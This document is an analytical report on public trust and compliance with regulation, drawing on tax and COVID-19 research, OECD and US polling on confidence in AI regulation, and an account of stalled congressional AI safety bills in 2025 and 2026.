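The political scientist Margaret Levi puts more weight on what a government delivers. Her *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (2019) lists three marks of a trustworthy government: it keeps its promises, makes decisions fairly, and is able and willing to punish free riders. People who trust such a government give what she calls *quasi-voluntary compliance*. For example, they pay legally required taxes largely out of confidence and a sense of obligation. The theory includes enforcement because taxpayers who see their neighbours evade tax have less reason to pay. Levi and Sacks (2009), in *Legitimating beliefs*, conclude that effective and fair governments can obtain compliance without excessive monitoring or punishment.

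It is harder to show that fair treatment causes people to obey. Tyler's best-known study interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. In the first round, everyone said they had never shoplifted, so he added answers such as "almost never" to find any variation. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, dispute that research has plausibly shown that fair policing makes people more law-abiding. They value fair procedure for its own sake but expect it to have only modest effects on compliance. *The limits of procedural justice* accepts that three decades of research have linked perceived fairness to perceived legitimacy, but finds little evidence that efforts to police more fairly substantially increase public cooperation.

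### Taxes

Tax is a demanding test of whether trust makes people comply, because people lose money by paying and one person's payment barely affects the services she receives. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, analysed interviews with 23,151 people in 18 African countries. Those who saw their government as competent, honest and fair were more willing to defer to the tax department, the police and the courts. However, the survey recorded what people thought they ought to do, and someone who agrees that the tax department has a right to collect tax may still underreport her income.

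Historical cases give more direct evidence of behaviour. Levi and colleagues write that Britain could introduce its first income tax only once citizens were convinced that the money would reach the treasury. In Australia in the 1970s, workers whose employers withheld tax from their pay protested against a system that let the well-off evade tax easily. Chileans comply with tax law more than Argentines do, and one explanation is that Chile's tax administration is strong and independent enough to deter evasion. Trust and enforcement are hard to separate in the Chilean case, because a competent tax office both earns trust and catches evaders.

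### COVID-19

The pandemic tested compliance in nearly every country at once. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. The study adjusted each country's estimated infection rate for factors such as altitude, season, income and population density, then tested 28 possible explanations for the remaining differences, one at a time.

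Countries with more trust in government had fewer COVID-19 infections, and the association with trust in other people was stronger. If these associations are causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9%. Doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by 40.3%. Among richer countries, where vaccines were widely available, both kinds of trust were also associated with higher vaccination rates. Neither kind was associated with the share of infected people who died.

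Bollyky and colleagues state that they did not design the study to identify causes. Trust in other people tends to be high where inequality and corruption are low, and testing one factor at a time cannot separate their effects. About 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained. Still, the leading indices of pandemic preparedness had no meaningful association with infections or death rates. An index of a country's capacity to manage AI could fail in the same way if it counts laws and budgets but does not measure public trust. The framework that Gandhi and colleagues proposed has no such measure.

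Studies of individuals find a smaller and less regular effect. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) combined 67 studies and found small to moderate correlations between political trust and both compliance and vaccination. Trust in health authorities mattered more for vaccination, and trust in government mattered more for compliance with other measures. A later review, *Political trust and health compliance during a health crisis* (2026), covered 151 studies from 62 countries and found that 63 of the studies (42%) reported non-significant, mixed or negative results. Both reviews could be right, because many individual studies will miss an effect that is small on average.

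High trust also had drawbacks. People who trusted President Trump were less likely to comply with rules or accept vaccination, so the benefit of trust depends on what the trusted person recommends. Devine and colleagues also cite research that found that more trusting countries were slower to impose strict measures, relying on recommendations instead, and had more deaths as a result.

### When the regulated parties are a few firms

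Pandemic rules had to change the behaviour of millions of people, much of it in their own homes. The strictest AI rules, such as requirements to test and secure the most capable models, apply to a few companies. An agency with legal powers and enough expert staff can inspect them whether or not the public trusts the agency.

Tyler and Mentovich similarly argue that punishing people for unhealthy eating would be nearly impossible, but that rules for food producers and distributors are probably easier to enforce and likely to seem more legitimate. They do not test this judgment, and none of the compliance research above concerns AI. If the reasoning carries over, public distrust should harm enforcement of rules on AI developers much less than it harmed enforcement of pandemic measures.

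The companies' own attitudes could still matter, because an inspector may not know what to ask for and the agency therefore depends partly on what engineers choose to disclose. Levi's theory suggests that a company will accept an expensive test more readily if it expects the regulator to impose the same test on its competitors. The theory is about citizens, though, and corporations also have lawyers, lobbyists and a duty to shareholders. A large company that dislikes a rule can fight it for years, and it has less to lose if the public has little regard for the regulator.

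Rules for people and organizations that *use* AI are more like tax law, because no agency can check every decision. Thousands of employers may use software to screen job applicants, for example, and their compliance depends more on whether managers think the rule is fair and believe others follow it.

### Where public consent still matters

Even rules aimed at a few developers depend on the public to help uncover harm. A nurse may be the first to notice that a diagnostic tool misses tumours, but she will report the problem only if she thinks it is worthwhile. In a rough parallel from the pandemic, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found more complete records in countries where people trusted health workers, perhaps because trusting people were more willing to get tested. Trust in government did not predict completeness. A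 reporting system for AI incidents might therefore work in a country where people have little trust in the government, if they trust whoever receives the reports.

People must also accept restrictions on tools they like. *A Cross-National Analysis of Trust and Support for Pandemic Response Measures* (2025) found that trust in various political institutions predicted support for health measures, which suggests that distrustful people would resist limits on AI more. Acceptance also depends on who is harmed. According to Tyler and Mentovich, smoking bans gained legitimacy once people recognized that smoke harmed bystanders, whereas harm to smokers themselves had never justified a ban in the same way. By that reasoning, people should more readily accept a rule that stops AI systems from giving instructions for a weapon than one that limits how long adults may talk to a chatbot.

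To accept official warnings about AI, people would have to believe in dangers that most of them have not seen. That belief can fade during a single crisis. *Autonomous and policy-induced behavior change during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the share of people in Germany who found government information about COVID-19 credible fluctuated but declined overall between April 2020 and April 2022. Yet more trust might not make people more alert. Devine and colleagues found no consistent relationship between political trust and how risky people thought the virus was. Trust may have led some people to believe the government's warnings and others to worry less because they relied on the government to keep them safe.

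Finally, people may have to accept drawbacks such as higher prices or a delay to a useful medical tool. Devine reviews a theory that trust matters most when a policy requires people to give something up for little or no gain of their own, or to wait a long time for the benefit. AI safety rules could do both, since their main benefit may be preventing an accident. Devine describes the evidence on trust and policy preferences as mixed, with some studies finding little or no effect. If the theory is right, a government with little public trust could still impose a testing rule whose cost falls on a few wealthy companies, but would struggle to keep a popular product off the market for a year.

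## Whom the public trusts to regulate AI

Many Americans want more AI regulation from a government they doubt can regulate well. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, almost the same share as in 2023. If both figures held for the same population, at least 28% would hold both views, because the two shares add up to 128%. If the two opinions were unrelated, the overlap would be about 41%.

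Aghion and colleagues' model predicts this combination when people distrust companies even more than officials. Nearly three in four Americans said technology firms were not doing enough to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). This evidence fits the model only loosely, because it comes from separate polls and none shows whether the people who distrust companies are the ones who want rules. Fear of AI explains part of the demand for regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little, but so did 43% of those who expected it to be very positive.

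The public can want AI rules without agreeing on who should make them. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The Annenberg survey asked only whether the federal government or the states should lead, and 52% chose the federal government.

### Confidence in governments across the OECD

In the OECD's 2025 survey, 42% of people on average thought their government was likely to regulate new technologies, such as AI, appropriately, so that businesses and citizens use them responsibly. The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) compares this with other tasks. It reports that 51% thought institutions were ready to protect lives in a large emergency, 41% expected the government to support people properly in an economic crisis, and 34% thought it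 balanced the interests of current and future generations well. Compared with these tasks, people do not think governments are especially bad at regulating AI.

The average has been stable since 2023, although AI changed a great deal in those two years. The share was 60% in Switzerland, 56% in Finland and 54% in Korea, but 30% in Ireland and 26% in Latvia. The word "appropriately" makes the answers hard to interpret, because someone who expects the rules to be too weak and someone who expects them to be too burdensome for small companies would both answer "unlikely".

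The survey also asked how confident people were that government agencies' own use of AI would meet six expectations. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) gives these averages:

| Expectation of government AI | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final decisions in critical areas | 37% |
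| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about where and how agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

About 35% of respondents were confident about none of the six expectations, and 22% were confident about five or six. The OECD counted only scores of 6 or more out of 10 as confident, so the 35% includes anyone who answered 5 to everything, as well as pessimists who answered 0. For each expectation, up to a quarter of respondents gave a neutral answer or said they did not know.

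These questions concern governments as users of AI, and one agency could use AI clumsily while another supervised AI companies well. But a government's failure in using AI might make people doubt its ability to regulate it. In the Netherlands, a government system for detecting benefit fraud led to false accusations against 26,000 families and disproportionately targeted those with dual nationality or migrant backgrounds. People who know of such cases have some reason to expect unfair treatment.

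People with financial worries also have lower expectations. Of them, 19% were confident about at least five of the six, nine percentage points lower than among people without such worries. Like the similar gap in general trust, this is only a correlation.

### What goes with optimism about government AI

The OECD used a regression to find out which views and characteristics go with higher expectations. A regression estimates how much an outcome differs with one factor while holding the others constant. In outline, the equation was:

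expectations met (0 to 6) = country average + 0.75 × (thinks the government would regulate new technologies appropriately) + other views of government + trust in the national government and civil service + knowledge of AI, age, sex and education

The equation predicts that a person who expects appropriate regulation is confident about 0.75 more of the six expectations than someone in the same country who doesn't expect it but matches on everything else in the equation. That is a large difference, because the average person is confident about only 2.2 of them. The table compares this difference with other results.

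| Difference between otherwise similar people | Extra expectations met, out of six |
|---|---|
| Thinks the government would regulate new technologies appropriately | 0.75 |
| Could explain AI to others, rather than not knowing what it is | 0.74 |
| Thinks the government balances the interests of current and future generations | 0.40 |
| Thinks the country will cut its greenhouse gas emissions | 0.39 |
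| Is aged 18 to 29, rather than 50 or over | 0.35 |
| Thinks public bodies use personal data only for legitimate purposes | 0.25 |
| Has a post-secondary degree, rather than not having finished upper secondary school | 0.12 |

Of people's views about government, confidence in regulation is the most strongly linked to optimism about government use of AI. Knowing what AI is has an almost equally strong link. The OECD sees potential for a virtuous cycle in which better governance makes people more optimistic about government use of AI, and good use of AI then raises trust.

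One survey cannot establish such a cycle. Liking the idea of government AI may itself lead people to expect the government to regulate AI sensibly. The two questions are also both about whether the government will handle AI well, and both use a scale from 0 to 10, so anyone who tends to give high scores will seem to confirm the link.

Optimism was less strongly linked to general trust than to confidence in regulation, but the equation may understate the role of trust. If trust leads people to expect good regulation, adjusting for that expectation removes part of trust's effect from the estimate. Colantone and Stanig identified the same problem in studies of voting.

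### Trusting people and trusting countries

People who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI. The OECD found no consistent pattern of this kind across countries, as high-trust countries are not always more optimistic than low-trust ones.

The two findings can both be true, as an invented example shows.

| | Share who trust the government | Expectations met, people who trust it | Expectations met, everyone else | National average |
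|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Country B | 30% | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

In both countries, people who trust the government expect one more success than people who don't. Twice as many people trust the government in Country A as in Country B, which by itself would make A's average 0.3 higher. But people in A expect 0.3 fewer successes than people in B with the same level of trust, so the two averages are equal. People in A might hold their government to a higher standard or remember a failed computer system. The OECD suggests that experience with digital public services and cultural attitudes to technology may explain such national differences.

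Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were among the eight least corrupt countries in Guriev and colleagues' study of mobile internet. Yet more than 40% of people in both Norway and the United Kingdom had low confidence in their government's use of AI, and the same was true in Latvia and the Slovak Republic. People in Switzerland were unusually positive.

National differences in confidence in government AI seem to follow confidence in regulation more closely. The OECD names seven member countries where more than 40% of people have low confidence in government AI, and four of them (Estonia, Ireland, Latvia and the Slovak Republic) are also among the five it singles out for low confidence in technology regulation. Korea and Switzerland rank high for confidence in both. This comparison covers only a few countries and is not a statistical test, and Britain complicates the pattern. Between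 2023 and 2025, confidence that the British government would regulate new technologies rose by at least five percentage points, and the share of people who thought an unpopular policy would be changed rose by more than ten, but scepticism about government AI was still widespread.

Adding up individual citizens' trust does not show how able a country is to govern AI. The claim that earlier shocks weakened this ability needs evidence that governments became less able to oversee AI where trust fell further, either across countries or within one country over time. The OECD's regression cannot provide that evidence because it compares people only with others in the same country. People's expectations of government also do not measure its ability. Estonia's economic affairs ministry launched an AI assistant for public services in 2022, yet only 33% of Estonians thought their government would regulate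 new technologies appropriately. They may be right about regulation, but a survey of expectations does not measure whether Estonian agencies have the staff and legal powers for it.

Views of AI also depend on things other than trust. Across the OECD, 41% of people aged 50 or over were confident about none of the six expectations, compared with 24% of those under 30, although older people trust the national government slightly more. In the United States, however, people under 30 are more worried than those over 60 about how fast AI is developing, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Worry about the technology evidently differs from doubt about the government's use of it.

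### American opinion by party

American polls in autumn 2026 found that the two parties differed on AI mostly in the size of the majority. In a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October found that majorities of both parties favoured stricter regulation (International Business Times, *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules*, 2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 also reports that poll's results on data centres, the large computing facilities AI depends on, in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

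| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Poll and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | AP-NORC, in Labow |
| The government should regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% | 19 | Reuters/Ipsos, in International Business Times |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 | Annenberg, in The Brighter Side of News |
| Government should limit the building of data centres | 69% | 43% | 26 | Reuters/Ipsos, in 商傳媒 |

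Data centres are the only issue on which the parties fall on opposite sides of 50%. They hardly differ on some aims. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats put more on the environment.

Voters also doubted that Washington took AI's risks seriously. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% said the Trump administration was not taking them seriously enough, or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. A third of Republicans shared the criticism of the administration. AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved. In November, Reuters/Ipsos found that 26% of registered voters approved and 56% disapproved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove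 of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The lower disapproval in the November poll does not show that Trump's standing improved, since approval was also lower and far more people gave neither answer.

#### Confidence follows the party in power

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that, in a February 2026 survey, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. CBS News similarly found that most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

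Democrats want AI regulation more than Republicans do but have less confidence in the government that would carry it out. This makes sense if they are judging a Republican administration that has resisted strict rules. Trust in the federal government as a whole also shifted between the parties after the presidency changed hands. This pattern weakens the claim that earlier shocks are responsible, because doubts that switch sides after an election look more like an opinion of the current leaders than lasting damage from factory closures or the 2008 crisis. However, Fox News found overall doubt high and barely changed from 2023, so a change of president may move the doubt from one party to the other without reducing it.

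#### The trade-off with China

Support for caution on AI depends heavily on whether pollsters say it could mean falling behind. Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach. In September, Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, and Americans were split, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Trump's voters in particular prioritized keeping the lead.

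Trump voters are divided, however, over whether AI safety should come before competition with China. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) separates those who identify with his MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement from those who do not. Among the non-MAGA group, 54% put safe and well-regulated AI first, even if China then develops AI faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42% on each side. A politician who argued for slowing down could expect broad agreement until an opponent brought up China, and would then lose many Republicans, but not all.

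#### Which party voters prefer on AI

Polls differ on which party the public trusts more with AI. In April 2026, Fox News found that 51% of registered voters preferred the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave the Republicans a small edge. Later that month, AP-NORC found a near tie, with 23% for the Democrats and 21% for the Republicans.

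The polls disagree partly because they offered different answers. Almost everyone in the Fox News poll picked a party. AP-NORC's respondents could also say they trusted neither, and 39% did, while nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Even among those who identified with a party, only about half thought their own party would do better on AI, and roughly three in ten trusted neither.

If voters give neither party credit for handling AI, a legislator may gain little by working on an AI bill. But voters do not yet treat AI as a test of party loyalty, so a member of Congress may risk less by working with the other party on it than on immigration or abortion. The polls cannot show which effect is stronger.

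### Whether citizens' panels raise acceptance

Some governments have consulted the public through citizens' panels, in which randomly selected people discuss an issue and give policymakers their views. In 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, it convened a panel of 60 Belgians to discuss the future of AI in the EU, and a report set out their views. The OECD describes the panel as a way to gather evidence on public attitudes, but gives no measure of whether it changed anyone's acceptance of AI rules.

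A panel could help. Tyler and Mentovich's research suggests that people accept decisions more readily when they have had a say. Americans also want more influence. In Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), respondents estimated that only 35% of federal elected officials' decisions match what most Americans would decide. Large majorities thought that giving the people more influence would help break the deadlock in Congress. The surveys also found bipartisan agreement on how to handle a range of issues, including the risks of AI.

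But a panel gives a say to only 60 people, and to raise trust more widely, everyone else has to hear about it and believe it mattered. Across the OECD, only 32% of people think a government would be likely to adopt proposals from a public consultation. Those who think so are about two percentage points more likely to trust the national government, after adjusting for other factors. Even if that link is causal, a panel that convinced one person in ten of this would raise trust by only about 0.2 percentage points. If the government then ignored the panel's advice, it could confirm the doubters' view.

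Consulting the public might affect acceptance of a specific rule more than it affects general trust. A survey experiment could test this cheaply by describing the same AI rule to two random groups, telling only one that a citizens' panel had recommended it, and comparing how many people in each group would accept the rule, including those who dislike it. Telling a third group that the panel had recommended something else would show whether asking people and then overruling them leads to less acceptance than not asking them.

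## Polarized legislatures and the making of AI law

A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans think the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general AI safety law. Polarization is a plausible reason, because most American laws need much more than a simple majority.

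### How a minority can block a popular law

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel set out the standard model of this problem in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). The president and each legislator have preferred policies on a single line, and each supports whichever of two options is closer to their own. Two rules make change difficult. In the Senate, opponents can hold up most bills with a *filibuster*, which takes 60 of the 100 senators to end. The president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all of them vote.

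In this example, the line measures the strictness of AI rules, from 0 (no rules) to 100, and the president prefers 20. The senators are ranked from least to most in favour of regulation.

- The *veto pivot* is the 34th senator. Tightening the rules against the president's wishes takes 67 votes, and the 67 senators most in favour are the 34th to the 100th. If the 34th refuses, the veto stands.
- The *filibuster pivot* is the 60th senator. Loosening the rules takes 60 votes, and the 60 senators most in favour of that are the 1st to the 60th.

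Existing policy cannot change if it lies between the positions of these two senators, because the veto pivot blocks any tightening and the filibuster pivot blocks any loosening. Political scientists call the range between the two positions the *gridlock interval*. Under a president who wanted strict rules, the pivots would be the 41st and 67th senators instead.

In an invented example, the senators start half a point apart, from 25.5 to 75. The parties then move apart, with the 50 senators who least favour regulation each moving down 15 points and the other 50 each moving up 15.

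| | Before the parties move apart | After |
|---|---|---|
| Veto pivot (34th senator) | 42 | 27 |
| Filibuster pivot (60th senator) | 55 | 70 |
| Width of the gridlock interval | 13 | 43 |

Suppose AI rules are scored by strictness, with the existing rules at 35 and the typical voter wanting 50, and senators are ranked from those who want the loosest rules to those who want the strictest. Before the parties move apart, a bill at 48 wins 67 votes, enough to override a veto, because the 34th senator prefers 42, which is slightly closer to the bill than to the existing rules. After the parties move apart, the 34th senator prefers 27, thinks the existing rules are already too strict and blocks any tightening. Neither the voters nor the average position in the Senate has changed. A president willing to sign the bill would make no difference, because supporters would still need the 41st senator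 to end a filibuster, and that senator now prefers 30.5.

Existing policy can also move down the line without a vote, because unchanged rules protect people less as AI systems become more capable. If the rules fell from 35 to 25, they would be below the veto pivot and Congress could act again, but only to tighten them to just under 29. In this model, polarization delays and limits the response to a fast-moving technology but does not rule it out.

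The model covers ideological polarization but not affective polarization. It also places all positions on a single dimension, whereas AI bills combine at least two disputes, over how strict the rules should be and whether federal law should replace state law.

### Polarization and the number of laws passed

The political scientist Sarah Binder measured gridlock in *Stalemate* (2003). She used newspaper editorials to list the prominent issues before each Congress since the late 1940s, then calculated the share on which Congress passed no law. Gridlock was more common when there were fewer moderates and when the House and Senate disagreed more. In *Polarized We Govern?* (2014), she reported that gridlock had risen over the decades and at times affected nearly three-quarters of the most prominent issues.

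Nolan McCarty's *The Policy Effects of Political Polarization* (2007) found that the ten least polarized Congresses since the Second World War passed almost 16 major laws each on average, while the ten most polarized passed slightly more than 10, about a third fewer. But there have been few Congresses to compare, and polarization rose alongside many other changes. Congress also now combines into one long law what it might once have passed as several, so counting laws may exaggerate the decline.

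James Curry and Frances Lee (2020) challenged the gloomier accounts in *The Limits of Party*. They found that most new laws, including landmark ones, still pass with bipartisan support, and that majority parties seldom enact their priorities when the other party is united against them.

Both findings can be true. Krehbiel's model implies that laws will usually have broad coalitions behind them, because bills with narrower support fail. Curry and Lee's evidence on enacted laws shows how Congress legislates when it succeeds, but not how many popular bills were never enacted. A polarized Congress can therefore still pass an AI law, most likely with votes from both parties.

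Earlier shocks could explain only part of any gridlock, because the parties in Congress were moving apart well before Chinese imports surged.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

The main federal AI proposals of 2025 and 2026 fared as follows.

| Proposal | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation | Passed the House in May 2025 | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025 |
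| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | House discussion draft, June 4, 2026 | Members drew the FRONTIER Act from it |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 | Not enacted by early December 2026 |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Under negotiation in the Senate in September 2026 | Talks had stalled by September 29 |

*Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) reports that the moratorium was part of a budget bill. After a backlash from both parties, even the moratorium's chief sponsor, Republican senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it.

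A dispute among Republicans explains this defeat better than polarization does. Senate rules protect such budget bills from a filibuster, so the Republican majority could have kept the moratorium without any Democratic votes. The vote also shows that the technology industry's influence has limits, since AI companies had much to gain from ten years without state rules.

However, the 99–1 result exaggerates how much senators agreed. Once a provision is certain to lose, its supporters have little reason to go on record for it, and Cruz's vote suggests this happened. Blocking a proposal is also easier than passing one. Senators who wanted strict federal rules could vote with senators who wanted none, as long as both preferred to leave state laws in place. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were still pursuing the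 idea by November 2025, circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

### The House bills of 2026

Six House members, three from each party, then tried to combine federal safety rules with limits on state laws, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the 269-page draft they released in June. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day.

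The draft would also *preempt*, or override, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. The preemption would last three years. The proposal drew immediate opposition from groups that otherwise wanted AI safety rules. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group had already begun an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

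The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft, followed in July (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It kept the three-year preemption. By mid-September, neither it nor any other AI safety bill had enough support to advance (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

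The House has no filibuster, so the FRONTIER Act did not need 60% support there, but the Speaker, Republican Mike Johnson, largely controls which bills reach a vote. Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China. Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax". A majority of the House might have voted for the bill, but nobody can know because House leaders have not held a vote.

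Disagreement within each party also made it harder to pass a law. Three Republicans had sponsored the June draft even though their leaders saw little need for a law. Some Democrats disliked preemption, while their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI. Hostility between the parties alone would not have produced these internal divisions.

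Competition with China probably influenced Johnson's position, but it does not fully explain it. The FRONTIER Act called for audits and reports, not a halt to development, so he could have supported the bill if he objected mainly to a pause. It may also be easier to say that AI rules would help China than to defend the companies that oppose those rules.

Technical change complicated the drafting. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat who had backed the June draft, wanted to add language on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he was also pressing for a September *markup*, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. It is hard to finish a bill that needs new provisions every time a system does something unexpected.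 Still, the sponsors had defined catastrophic risk and decided which companies to cover, so uncertainty had not prevented them from writing a usable bill.

Congress also had little time. The bill was introduced less than eight weeks before the September session, which was brief. Shutt (2026) notes in *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI* that members would then leave to campaign until mid-November. But the schedule was partly a choice. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

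### The Senate talks

The Senate stall is stronger evidence for the gridlock model. The Republican leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Cruz was negotiating with her over a committee vote. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed at least seven Democrats to overcome a filibuster. Cruz said the two sides had not agreed. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that he and Klobuchar ruled out committee action before the election.

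The parties differed on substance. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted independent testing and opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak. Republicans stressed the industry's role in setting any standard. Thom Tillis, a Republican, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but thought regulation should start with the companies themselves.

Yet some proposals crossed party lines. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Thune and Klobuchar's talks built on similar legislation they had moved through committee in the previous Congress. Several senators said AI regulation hardly came up at the Republicans' policy lunch on September 15, so the party did not seem to have a firm position.

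Lack of time was also a bigger obstacle in the Senate, where a bill can pass quickly only if nobody objects. In mid-September, John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he thought passing any other AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and unlikely even in the weeks after them. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, cited the short session and other priorities. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reports that by late September, the only step Congress could plausibly take before the election was a weak measure on electricity costs.

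Trump's opposition raised the threshold further, to the 67 votes needed to override a veto, and many Republican senators would have had to defy their own president weeks before an election. Polarization makes such defiance rarer, because a legislator from a safe seat usually has more to fear from their own party's voters than from the other party's. A president who disliked regulation could have vetoed the same bill in a less divided era, but an override would have been more likely.

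### Money and lobbying

Lobbying could explain Congress's failures under both parties better than polarization does. Janet Haven, who runs the research organization Data & Society, argues that both parties have long given way to the technology industry's money and access. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, made a similar complaint after the election: "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it." In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, Haven (2026) expects the industry to court the Democrats now that they have won.

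This explanation fits bills that never reach a vote, because a quiet delay leaves little record of who caused it, but it fits the moratorium's defeat poorly. The industry is also divided, and some of the warnings that prompted the September bills came from AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said he will advocate strong federal and state rules. Massie replied that technology executives write the laws that regulate them. If Massie is right, the industry might influence what an AI law requires rather than whether Congress passes one.

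Campaign spending protected the AI industry less than it may have expected. Leading the Future, an industry-funded political action committee (PAC), lost the only competitive race it entered in November, in South Carolina, while PACs that favour AI safety rules did well. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less as a result. One lost race is weak evidence for that, especially in an election that went against Republicans almost everywhere.

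### AI in the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. They flipped at least seven Republican seats in the Senate and more than two dozen in the House, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026).

AI was on voters' minds, but it probably did not decide the election. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, report an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined two issues, and naming an issue may lead people to overstate its effect on their vote. Hashim judges that AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that it was rarely the headline issue. Voters approved more than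 30 local measures restricting data centres, but a voter can oppose a data centre because of its water use without having an opinion on testing AI models.

In late October, a Democratic group called Tomorrow Together began a $4 million advertising campaign that may have made AI more partisan. It targeted four House Republicans who had voted for the budget bill containing the moratorium. In polls the group commissioned, voters in those districts trusted Democrats seven to ten points more than Republicans to hold AI executives accountable. National polls had found almost no such gap. If AI becomes a Democratic issue, Republicans will have more reason to deny Democrats a victory on it.

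### The votes needed in 2027

The morning after the election, Hashim projected that the Democrats would win up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Even if they won that many and all supported an AI bill, it would still need Republican votes.

| To pass a bill | Republican senators needed | Republican House members needed |
|---|---|---|
| If Trump signs it | 4, to end a filibuster | None |
| If Trump vetoes it | 11 | 29 |

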